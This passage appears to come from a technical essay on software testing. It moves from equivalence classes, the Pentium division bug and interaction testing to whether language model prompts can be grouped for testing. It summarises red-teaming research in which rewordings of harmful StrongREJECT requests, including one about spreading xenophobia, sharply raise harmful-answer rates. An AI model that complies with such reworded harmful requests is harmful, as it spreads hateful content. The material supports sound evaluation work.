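The Pentium divided numbers step by step, somewhat like long division. At each step it used the leading bits of the divisor and of the current remainder to look up the next digit of the answer in a table. The table had 2,048 cells, of which the method used about a thousand. Five of these contained 0 instead of 2. A division that reached one of the five got a wrong digit, which later steps could not correct. Intel estimated that this would happen to one in nine billion random pairs of numbers. It first played the problem down, then offered to replace every affected chip and set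 aside $475 million for the cost.

A tester who knew only the rules of arithmetic might have grouped divisions by the signs and sizes of the numbers, with separate classes for zero and for divisions without a remainder. There are few such classes, and it is easy to tell which one a pair of numbers belongs to. But the large classes contained a few failures among billions of correct results, and the specification set no limit near those failures, so boundary tests would have missed them.

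Someone who knew about the table could have made a class for each cell, containing every division that uses it. This gives about a thousand classes, and a simulation of the method can determine which cells a division uses without running the chip. The classes overlap because one division uses many cells. Hamlet and Taylor note that overlapping classes can be homogeneous only if they agree where they overlap. These classes do not quite agree, since some divisions that use a correct cell also use a missing one. But practically every division in the five classes for the missing cells goes wrong, so one test in each would have been enough. Checking the cells directly against the formula for the table would have been simpler still, and after 1994 chip makers also began to prove dividers correct for all inputs.

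Testing random pairs on a finished Pentium would probably have found an error within a day, if a second method of division had checked the answers, because the chip could perform over a million divisions a second. A failure rate of one in nine billion is too low for random testing to catch in a slower system, or in one whose outputs a person has to judge.

### Combinations of classes

Most programs have more than two inputs, and the number of combined classes is the product of the number of classes for each input. Ostrand and Balcer give the example of a command called find, which searches a file for a piece of text. They consider seven properties, such as the length of the search text, whether it is in quotation marks and whether the file exists. One property has four variants, five have three and one has two, so there are 4 × 3^5 × 2 = 1,944 combinations.

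Many of these contradict themselves, such as one that requires an empty search text containing several spaces. Rules that exclude them reduce the number to 678. If the file does not exist, the command should give the same error whatever the user is searching for, so one test is enough for that case. Treating four error conditions this way leaves 125 tests, and doing the same for three unusual cases leaves 40. The last two reductions depend on the tester's judgment that certain differences don't matter.

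The same method produced 1,022 tests for 91 procedures in a larger system, and these tests exposed 39 bugs. After the developers corrected them, an independent group found 61 further problems, 19 of which were bugs in the program itself. So the tests had missed about a third of the bugs known by then, even though they were designed to cover every part of the specification.

Interaction testing is a more systematic way to reduce the number of combinations. It assumes that a failure depends on only a few conditions at once. If the shop's software fails for all heavy parcels, the failure depends on one condition, but if it fails for them only when the customer pays with a gift card, it depends on two. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the percentage of reported failures in several kinds of software that needed no more than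 a given number of conditions.

| Conditions needed, at most | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| 5 | | 99% | 96% | |
| 6 | | 100% | 100% | |

Testing every small combination of settings takes far fewer tests than testing every joint setting, because each test covers many small combinations at once. Thirty-four on/off switches have about 17 billion joint settings. Each test sets all 34 switches, so it covers one setting of each of the 5,984 groups of three. Thirty-three well-chosen tests can cover all eight settings of every group of three, and 85 can cover all 16 settings of every group of four.

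If no failure involves more than four switches, those 85 tests are as good as all 17 billion. Kuhn and his colleagues call this kind of testing effectively exhaustive, provided that each variable has only a few values and the program's behaviour does not depend on complicated sequences of events. An order amount in cents has far too many possible values, so the tester first has to divide them into classes. The stray branch at 780,234 cents depends on only one variable, yet interaction testing will miss it if the tester puts that value in a class with all other large orders.

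The table also covers only failures that people noticed and reported. A bug that needs eight conditions to trigger it might have existed in one of these systems without ever causing a failure. Still, judging by the numbers, most failures in ordinary software are probably fairly simple, which gives testers a better reason than lack of time for leaving out combinations.

### When classes find more than random tests

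Dividing inputs into classes takes work, and a tester could spend that time running more random tests. Let θ be the proportion of all inputs that fail. The chance that n random tests find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − θ)^n

If a proportion θ₁ of the inputs fails in the first class, θ₂ in the second and so on, and the tester runs n₁ tests in the first class, n₂ in the second and so on, the chance becomes

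1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × …

If 10 of a program's 1,000 possible inputs fail, two random tests have a 1.99% chance of finding a failure. Dividing the inputs into two classes and testing one input from each may do far better, about the same, or worse.

| First class | Second class | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 inputs, all fail | 990 inputs, none fail | 100% |
| 500 inputs, 10 fail | 500 inputs, none fail | 2.00% |
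| 500 inputs, 5 fail | 500 inputs, 5 fail | 1.99% |
| 10 inputs, none fail | 990 inputs, 10 fail | 1.01% |

Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, worked out mathematically when each method does better. Classes help most when at least one of them has a high concentration of failing inputs. They make testing less effective when the tester runs too many tests on small classes where nothing fails, as in the last row of the table. Weyuker and Jeng also proved that dividing the inputs into equally large classes and running the same number of tests on each never does worse than random testing.

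*Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) extends this result to classes of different sizes. If the number of tests in each class is proportional to the size of the class, partitioning does at least as well as random testing, no matter which inputs fail. Under certain conditions, proportional allocation is the only way to distribute tests that guarantees this.

The guarantee is little help to someone looking for a boundary mistake. In the shipping function, only about one test in every 600 trillion would use an order of exactly $100. A tester who starts with that value because programmers are known to make mistakes there gives up the guarantee.

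Hamlet and Taylor's results support this way of choosing tests. They extended a simulation published by Duran and Ntafos in 1984, which compared 25 random tests with one test from each of 25 classes. In each simulated class, the program had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all inputs, and otherwise failed on fewer than 5% of them. Hamlet and Taylor varied the number of classes, the failure rates and the number of tests, and random testing was always at least 80% as effective as testing by class. In one of the original cases, 32 random tests did as well on average as 25 tests from separate classes.

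They object to their own simulation because about 4% of all inputs failed, far more than would fail in a program ready for release. So they tried other models, and found a clear advantage for partitioning only when it directed more tests to where failures were likely. Making the classes more nearly homogeneous hardly helped. They recommend what they call suspicion testing, with extra tests for routines that were written by the least experienced programmer, changed late in the project or already known to be troublesome.

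These findings are compatible with the importance that Goodenough and Gerhart gave to homogeneity, because only exact homogeneity allows a tester to infer the result for every input in a class from a single test. A class in which 99.9% of the inputs pass is nearly homogeneous, but one successful test in it is weak evidence that no input fails. Establishing exact homogeneity takes a proof. Without a proof, according to Hamlet and Taylor, passing one test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that the program fails less than about once in 25 uses.

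*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) compares the two methods again and argues that some earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of partitioning were wrong.

The comparison also depends on how long each test takes. Böhme and Paul imagine an ideal method that never tests the same homogeneous class twice, and ask how much slower each of its tests can be before random testing overtakes it. To cover classes that together contain a proportion x of all inputs, the ideal method has to take less than

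1 / (e × x × (1 − x))

times as long per test as random testing, where e is about 2.718. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds and x is 90%, the limit is 41 milliseconds. At 99% it rises to about 370 milliseconds, because random tests increasingly land in classes that earlier tests have already covered.

This measure weights each class by its share of the inputs, so the single order value of 780,234 cents has almost no effect on it. Finding that value with random tests at 10 milliseconds each would take 16 months on average. A constraint solver would be much faster, even if it took minutes.

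### Why software resists interpolation

Engineers in other fields also test only a few cases and draw conclusions about the rest. If a beam bends by two millimetres under one tonne and four under two tonnes, an engineer can be fairly sure it will bend by about three millimetres under one and a half tonnes. The beam's response is continuous, which means a small enough change in the load changes the bending only slightly.

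David Parnas, a software engineer, explained why programs do not allow this kind of inference in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He had just resigned from a panel advising the US government on computing for a planned missile defence system, because he thought nobody could make the software trustworthy. He argued that the functions describing software are not continuous, so changing a single bit of the input can change the output completely. Correct results for two inputs are therefore not enough to justify a conclusion about an input between them.

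Digital circuits are not continuous either, but Parnas noted that they usually consist of many copies of a few small parts, and engineers can test each part exhaustively. The adding unit in a multiplier, for example, has only eight possible inputs. Software has an enormous number of possible states and much less repetition, so testers can rarely reduce it to a few small parts.

The shipping function charges nothing to ship orders of 780,233 and 780,235 cents but $999 to ship an order of 780,234 cents, so the closeness of two order values is no reason to expect the same fee. A tester can still infer the fee for 780,235 from the fee for 780,233, because both orders follow the same path through the code and that path always sets the fee to zero.

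## Whether a language model's inputs form equivalence classes

The shoe shop's model might correctly refuse a refund to a customer who writes "I bought these boots 45 days ago, can I return them?" The staff would like to conclude that it will also refuse one who writes "Got the boots about six weeks back, OK to send them in?" The tester could justify such a conclusion about the shipping function from its code. But the language model has no hand-written branch for late returns, so the tester has to group messages some other way. There would have to be few groups, the tester would have to be able to recognise them without running the model, and the model would have to handle every message in a group the same way.

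### Prompts that leave the model in the same state

Ordinary programs often discard part of their input early. If the shop's search box converts everything to lower case, "Red boots" and "red boots" are identical from then on, and one test covers both. A language model might also discard differences between prompts. It represents each token of the prompt as a long list of numbers and recalculates these lists layer by layer. The final list for the last token, called the last-token state, determines the probabilities for the first token of the answer. If two prompts led to the same last-token state, these probabilities would be the same for both.

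Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the function from prompts to last-token states is almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts lead to different states. The theorem applies to decoder-only transformers, the kind of network behind most chatbots. It assumes that the network consists of very smooth (real-analytic) functions and that its starting weights come from a continuous random distribution, such as a bell curve. It also assumes that training adjusts the weights to reduce error in a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

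The proof takes two different prompts and treats the distance between their states as a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one set of weights that gives the two prompts different states. Random starting weights therefore give them different states with probability one. Training steps cannot flatten a region with volume into a set without any, so the states almost surely remain different after training. The number of prompts is finite, so the result also holds for all pairs at once.

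Someone could still deliberately build a model with collisions, for example by giving two tokens the same starting numbers. To check ordinary models, Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and other text, and compared the last-token states for all 5 billion pairs. They counted a distance below one millionth as a collision and found none. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.62 apart.

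They then picked the ten prompts with the closest states and added every token in the vocabulary to each of them. For Google's Gemma 3, this gives about 2.6 million prompts. Comparing every pair of continuations of the same prompt took 343 billion comparisons and again found no collisions. The number of pairs sounds more impressive than the number of prompts because it grows with the square of the number of prompts. Both numbers are negligible next to V^n, so the theorem supports the general claim, and the searches mainly show that real models behave as it predicts.

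The theorem also treats the states as numbers with unlimited precision, while a computer rounds them. Suppose a last-token state consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. Then there are at most 2^65,536 different states. With a vocabulary of 200,000, each token contributes 17.6 bits, so at lengths of 3,722 tokens or more, there are more prompts than states and some prompts must share a state. At a million tokens, there are on average at least 10^5,281,300 prompts per state.

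Nikolaou and colleagues also rounded the weights of several models to 8 or 4 bits and found no collisions. Their result doesn't affect the limit, which depends on the precision of the states and applies to any weights. But the counting argument has no practical use for a tester, because it doesn't identify any pair of prompts that share a state. Even if it did, the two prompts would only have to give the same probabilities for the first token of the answer. For later tokens, the model also uses the states it has stored for earlier parts of the prompt, which may differ.

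*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the theorem from internal states to the probabilities of the answers. Under the same conditions, two different standing instructions almost surely give at least slightly different probabilities. If prompts counted as equivalent only when they gave exactly the same probabilities, every prompt would be in its own class.

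Two inputs can belong to the same equivalence class even if the program represents them differently. The shipping function, for example, stores 780,233 and 780,235 as different numbers but charges nothing for either order. Two prompts to an injective model may likewise get the same verdict, but a tester can't establish this by showing that the model has discarded the difference between them.

Before a message reaches the model, the shop's software could remove double spaces and convert everything to lower case. All messages that look the same afterwards would form a true equivalence class. This would group "Red boots" with "red boots", but not the messages from the two customers who ask about their six-week-old boots in different words.

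### Prompts with the same verdict

Sorting prompts into those that pass and those that fail gives two homogeneous classes, but as with the shipping function, the tester has to run a prompt to learn which class it belongs to. For a language model, if the threshold is one bad answer in a thousand, this can take thousands of runs of the same prompt, and a grader has to judge each answer.

A quick way to predict whether a model will answer a prompt well would help testers sort prompts into classes. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) defines this prediction as a task and provides a set of slightly reworded prompts for it. But an imperfect predictor will put some failing prompts in the class it marks as safe, so a tester can't infer from one success in that class that the rest will pass.

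### Prompts with the same meaning

People would naturally put the two questions about old boots in the same class because they mean the same thing. But even if every meaning could be expressed in 10^100 ways, grouping the 10^903 or so ordinary texts of 1,000 tokens by meaning would still leave about 10^803 classes. For a narrow job such as handling returns, a tester might manage with a few hundred kinds of request, provided the model treats all wordings of each request alike.

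Angell and colleagues tested this with 309 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, including one that asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. They had the model Grok-3 reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the models under test. They then estimated the chance of a harmful answer to each version, using a method that needs far fewer samples than counting harmful answers.

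| Model | Chance of a harmful answer, original wording | Highest chance among the 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 1 in 1.1 million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7.7 million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

For Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B, the worst rewording asked how xenophobic beliefs can be "most potently spread". Sending Phi-4 the original request a thousand times will almost certainly produce no harmful answer, while sending the rewording ten times has an 88% chance of producing at least one. The table compares each original with the worst of 25 versions, so the differences are larger than a typical rewording would produce. The models are also small. Still, with a threshold of one bad answer in a thousand, the failure set of all three models includes the rewording but not the original.

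Earlier research had found that even smaller changes could have large effects. Sclar and colleagues showed in 2023 that reformatting a prompt without changing its meaning could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 grade-school maths problems into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers in 50 ways, making 50 versions of the set that required the same steps to solve. Google's Gemma2-9B scored over 12 points higher on its best version than on its worst, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini about 15 points higher. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing the names.

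Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the models were imitating solutions from their training data instead of reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* disputes this, arguing that many of the reported drops in accuracy are statistically weak and partly due to biases in the dataset. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart. Chance alone can therefore explain a gap of 12 or 15 points.

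However, any gap between scores is evidence against homogeneous classes. The models always chose the most probable token, so they gave the same answer each time to the same prompt. If a model had solved either all 50 versions of each problem or none of them, its score would have been the same on every set. Because the scores varied, the models must have solved some versions of a problem and failed others.

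### Stable averages and unstable answers

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from two tests of factual knowledge (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two of mathematics (GSM8K and MATH-500), and gave them to 13 models. They discarded rewordings that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, and used two automatic checks to remove any that had changed the meaning. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed in 92% to 98% of cases that the two questions asked exactly the same thing. A stricter check with several judges did not change the conclusions.

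The models again chose the most probable token every time, so any difference between answers came from the wording. GPT-4.1 was the strongest of the study's OpenAI models on factual questions, and its results show that an average can be misleading.

| Test | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy over all wordings | Questions whose result depends on the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 29.7% |
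| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% |

On SimpleQA, rewording the questions lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, yet it changes the result for almost a third of them. (On the factual tests, a model can answer correctly, answer incorrectly or decline to answer.) Gains on some questions offset losses on others. The accountant at the shoe shop could accept this, since the overall failure rate hardly changes. But a tester who has tried one wording of each question knows much less about the other wordings than the average suggests.

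Larger models in the Qwen 3 family were more consistent, and so were models that wrote out their reasoning first, but neither size nor reasoning removed the problem, and they may not help on other tasks. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines models that score a recorded attempt at a task against a written instruction. Within a model family, the larger models tended to be more sensitive to the wording of the instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 more consistent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less consistent.

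Two studies of newer models seem more reassuring. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models misuse what they remember about a user, includes a check with 50 reworded samples. In one category, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate went from 36% to 34% after rewording, and Gemini 3 Pro's went from 68% to 76%. In another, GPT-5.2's stayed at 52%.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four language models on small dilemmas, such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Across 262 reworded prompts, none of the models showed a statistically reliable shift in what it chose to protect first. The paper cautions that this does not mean rewording never has an effect.

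Both results concern averages, which were fairly stable in the older models too. A drop from 36% to 34% of 50 samples is a drop from 18 failures to 17. One sample may have changed from fail to pass, or nine may have changed from fail to pass and eight from pass to fail. Finding out whether a newer model treats all wordings of a request alike requires comparing individual samples.

It is also hard to predict which wording will make a model do badly. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes a benchmark by Cao and others on which even strong open models did much worse with their least favourable wordings, which were often unpredictable. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a model to find rewordings that lead to factual errors in a small Qwen model. The rewordings also caused errors in larger models, which made fewer mistakes on any one rewording but still failed on the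 worst of several.

Spelling mistakes can also matter, though people hardly notice them. According to *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o solved 90% of 100 maths problems when it worked step by step, but only 70% after the researchers swapped some of their letters. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may cope better.

Developers can try to make a model more consistent by having it consider several wordings before it answers. When Faghih and colleagues did this on SimpleQA, six of seven models gave more correct answers. But the models also declined to answer less often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%.

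### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring

A class can look mixed because the test oracle makes mistakes. Many older studies scored multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the options, such as "A" and "B", and taking the highest as its choice, without reading the model's answer. Others searched the answer for an exact string. A model that chose the right option but expressed it in an unexpected form could get no credit, and a change in the prompt could easily change the form.

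Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this explains much of the sensitivity in earlier results. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates with different instructions and answer formats. With the older scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable.

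These findings cast doubt on the most dramatic figures from the early studies. But Hua and colleagues also ran a better test of homogeneity, in which people graded the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. All 12 answers got the same grade for 73% of the questions overall, 88% of those from SimpleQA, and only 52% of those from GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions.

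Hua and colleagues take this as further evidence that the wording of the template makes little difference. But it also means that 27% of the classes are mixed even with human graders, which matters to anyone who wants to run one version and infer the rest. Their results are compatible with those of Faghih and colleagues. Better scoring removes most of the variation in average accuracy, but a substantial share of questions still get a right answer in one wording and a wrong one in another.

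### Gibberish that works like a question

Classes based on meaning also leave out prompts that have no meaning to a person but get much the same answers as an ordinary question. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, find such prompts by generating 100 answers to an ordinary prompt and then searching for another prompt that makes those answers as probable as possible. The search replaces one token at a time and keeps replacements that help. The result is often unreadable. For "Describe the star formation process", it is a string that starts with "Produ bundcules" and ends with "of stars efect".

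Melamed and colleagues measure how similarly two prompts behave with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average difference between an answer's log probability under the original prompt and under its replacement. A value of zero means the probabilities are identical. The gibberish about stars scores 4.4, so a typical answer to the original prompt is about 80 times less probable with the gibberish. The researchers also showed GPT-4 the 100 answers and asked it to guess the prompt. Its guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", scores 16.3, so a typical answer is about 12 million times less probable with that guess.

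Across 100 prompts, gibberish that started from GPT-4's guess at the original prompt ended up closer in effect to the original than the guess was in 92% of cases. Readable prompts with similar meanings can therefore differ more in their effects than a sentence and a string of nonsense. This does not show that gibberish is generally closer in effect to a prompt than a good paraphrase is, because GPT-4 never saw the original and sometimes guessed a somewhat different question.

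Many of these "evil twins" also worked on models other than the one used to find them. GPT-4, used as the judge, gave its top rating to 75 of the 100 answers from Google's Gemini Pro and 62 from GPT-4 itself, but only 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. These are older models, so newer models may give different figures.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined 208 such prompts for a small open model, Pythia-6.9B. Each ten-token prompt made the model produce exactly the same continuation as an ordinary text did. They could delete about a fifth of the tokens without changing the continuation. The last token was nearly always essential and usually led naturally into the continuation. People who saw both the prompt and the continuation could often tell which tokens mattered, so these prompts are less mysterious than they look.

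They then replaced each remaining token in turn with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens. For 76% of the tokens, at least one replacement left the continuation unchanged, and on average about 300 did, though half the tokens had 15 or fewer. Small groups tended to contain related words, such as "Ireland" and "Irish", but large ones often contained unrelated tokens.

These groups are equivalence classes, since all members of a group lead to the same output when the model always picks the most probable token. (This is compatible with injectivity, because the probabilities can differ slightly without changing which token is most probable.) But Rakotonirina and colleagues found the groups by running every replacement, and each group holds only for one position in one prompt. A tester could not have predicted the members of the larger groups.

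### Grids, neurons and combinations

Even without homogeneous classes, a tester can use groups of inputs to decide what to try. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro et al., 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software with a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as handling negation or names, and whose columns are types of test. One type uses simple cases with known answers. An invariance test changes an input in a way that should not affect the output, and a directional test changes it in a way that should affect the output predictably.

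For the shoe shop, the row for dates might include a plain request to return boots after 45 days, which the model should refuse. An invariance test would change the customer's name. A directional test would change 45 days to 20, and the model should then accept the return. Because the shop's rule has a definite limit, the tester can also use boundary testing, as in ordinary software, and try orders that are 29, 30 and 31 days old.

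In a study by Ribeiro and colleagues, practitioners who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those who did not. CheckList's grid helps testers remember things they would have forgotten. It has a manageable number of cells, and testers can usually tell which cell a message belongs to. But nobody has a reason to expect that all messages in a cell pass or fail together, so a successful test of one message does not show that the others would pass.

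Testers of ordinary programs can also derive classes from the code. This does not work well for a language model, because nearly every prompt runs the same multiplications and additions on different numbers. Mixture-of-experts models do have a kind of branch, because a small network sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. If it picks 8 of 256 experts, there are about 410 trillion possible selections for one token in one layer, far too many to test.

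*DeepXplore* (Pei and colleagues, 2017) proposed neuron coverage as a substitute. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons (its small computing units) whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. The reasoning is that a set of tests that activates more neurons should explore more of the network's behaviour, much as tests that run more lines of code explore more of a program.

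Experiments on image classifiers gave little support to this idea. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li et al., 2019) found no strong correlation between the coverage of a set of natural images and the number of those images that the network misclassified. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada et al., 2020) found that raising coverage led to fewer detected defects and made the test images less natural.

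Tests can activate every neuron at least once and still leave almost all combinations of active neurons untested, because a network with a million neurons has 2^1,000,000 possible on/off patterns. A single neuron may also contribute a little to many unrelated outputs, while a line of code often has a purpose that a tester can check.

Interaction testing needs settings with only a few values each, but a token position has 200,000 possible values. Covering all combinations of tokens at two given positions takes at least V^2 tests, or 40 billion, because each test covers only one combination. With prompts of 1,000 tokens and GPT-6 Astra's price of $10 per million input tokens, this would cost at least $400 million. Covering all combinations at three positions would cost at least $80 trillion.

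Most of these prompts would be gibberish, and the meaning of a sentence rarely depends on whether a word comes twelfth or thirteenth. Combining properties of the whole message makes more sense. The shop could list 34 yes-or-no properties, such as whether the customer is angry, mentions a gift card or claims to be the manager. The 33 tests that cover every group of three switches would cover every group of three properties too, as long as all the combinations make sense.

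For switches, those tests would find every failure that depends on up to three of them, because a switch has only one way to be on. But a message can express anger in countless ways, and the model may handle some correctly and others not. The 33 messages try each combination in only one or a few wordings.

### How many tests an imperfect class needs

The number of tests that a mixed class needs depends on how rare its failures are. If a proportion θ of its messages fails, the chance that n random tests find at least one failure is again 1 − (1 − θ)^n. For this to reach 95%, n has to be at least

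ln(0.05) / ln(1 − θ) ≈ 3/θ

| Failure rate in the class | Tests for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If a class of inputs fails at a rate of 0.001, it takes about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A single test would pass 99.9% of the time, and 100 tests would all pass about 90% of the time.

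Suppose the shop divides its messages into 100 equally common classes, and the model fails in only one of them, on 1 in 1,000 messages. Running 3,000 tests in every class, or 300,000 in all, has a 95% chance of finding a failure. Testing 300,000 messages drawn at random from all the shop's traffic gives the same chance, because about 3,000 of them will come from the faulty class. As Hamlet and Taylor found for ordinary programs, dividing inputs into classes helps only if the tester has some reason to suspect the class with the failures. If the staff correctly suspect messages about late returns, they need only 3,000 tests of those messages for the same 95% chance.

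The tests also need to vary in wording. A failure rate of one in 1,000 can mean that every wording has a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a bad answer. The tester can then send the same message 3,000 times and expect about three failures. The same rate can also mean that one wording in 1,000 fails every time and the others never do. Sending the same message 3,000 times will then almost certainly find nothing, and the tester needs 3,000 different wordings. The results of Angell and colleagues suggest that real models combine both patterns, with some chance of a bad answer for many wordings and a much higher chance for a few.

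## What a sample of inputs can show, whatever the size of the space

### Estimating a failure rate

A tester needs about 3,000 random messages to catch a failure rate of one in 1,000, whether the messages come from a set of a million or a set of 10^903. The size of the set is not part of that calculation, and it barely matters for estimating the failure rate either.

Suppose the shoe shop draws N messages at random from its traffic, gets one reply to each and finds that a proportion p̂ of the replies break a rule. The true rate, p, is the proportion it would find if it could go on sampling for ever. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a limit on the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

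P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side can be at most 0.05, so the shop needs

N ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2ε²)

For a margin of one percentage point (ε = 0.01), this comes to about 18,400 messages. The formula doesn't include vocabulary size or context length, so a model that accepts a million tokens needs no more tests than one that accepts a thousand.

If the shop draws its N messages without repeats from a total of M, the typical error is multiplied by √((M − N)/(M − 1)), which is 0.90 for 18,400 draws from 100,000 messages and practically 1 for draws from all possible inputs. Increasing the number of possible messages from 100,000 to V^n therefore makes the typical error only about 11% larger.

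A margin of one percentage point is far too coarse for a failure that happens once in 50,000 messages. For rare failures, the typical error as a fraction of the rate is about 1/√(Np), where Np is the number of failures the tester should expect to see. To reduce that error to 10%, the shop would need to see about 100 failures. At one in 50,000, that takes five million messages, or five months of traffic.

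The result describes only the kind of input the tester drew. If the shop filled 18,400 prompts with random tokens, it would learn the model's failure rate on gibberish to within a percentage point, but almost nothing about how often the model fails on customers' messages. The sample also has to be fresh. If the developer retrains the model on the failures and the shop reruns the same messages, the new score may only show that the model has learned those messages.

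### When no test fails

Testers often see no failures at all. After N tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it reverses the calculation that gave 3,000 tests for a rate of one in 1,000. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to a sample of 100,000 conversations, in which a behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

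A hundred thousand tests without a failure still leave room for a failure rate of up to three in 100,000. At that rate, a service with a billion requests a day would fail about 30,000 times a day, and the shoe shop, with its million messages a month, would get about 30 forbidden promises a month. A model that breaks the refund rule once in 50,000 messages on average has about a one-in-seven chance of getting through 100,000 test messages without breaking it.

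To show with 95% confidence that a system will average less than one failure over some period of use, a tester needs about three times as many tests as there will be uses, all without a failure. The NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli explained what this means for aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A common target for software that could crash an airliner is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this target takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand computers running in parallel would still need 342 years.

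Butler and Finelli also examined ways to reduce the testing needed. One is to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as programmers correct bugs, but they found that this still takes far too much testing. Another is to have separate teams write several versions of the program, so that the system fails only if the versions fail together. If two versions each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, they will both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But confirming that they fail together so rarely takes as much testing as confirming the same rate for a single program, and experiments had already cast doubt on whether versions fail independently. The shoe shop would face the same difficulty if it used a second language model to check the first one's replies and multiplied the two failure rates.

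Language models are easier to test than aircraft software in one respect, because a tester can send many requests at once. At GPT-6 Astra's limit of 15,000 requests a minute, three billion requests would take 139 days. With 1,000-token prompts, the requests would cost $30 million, not counting output and grading. If none failed, the tester could be confident that the failure rate was below one in a billion. A model that receives a billion requests a day could still have up to about one failure a day.

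### Replaying real conversations

A new model has no users yet, so its developer has no real traffic to sample when estimating how often it will fail in use. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, use conversations with the previous model instead. Their method, deployment simulation, picks a random user message from recent ChatGPT conversations, keeps the conversation up to and including that message, and replaces the old model's reply with one from the new model.

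Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or invented search results. An automated audit also looks for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the list. After the release, the researchers apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates of misbehaviour with those found before release.

The forecast rates therefore describe single replies to messages that people sent to an earlier model. The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out business customers on the Enterprise plan, programmers who use the models through the API, and conversations with attached files.

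The 1.3 million conversations cover four releases, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of three earlier models. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with a test set OpenAI already used, made up of real prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. For kinds of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the older test set in 7 of 13 (54%). Thirteen cases are not many, and including smaller changes narrowed the gap to 20 of 27 for the simulation and 16 of 27 for the test set.

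Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind. The team registered them in March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the results. Their first hypothesis was that the simulation would do better than assuming no change in any rate from GPT-5.2. The results did not support this. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

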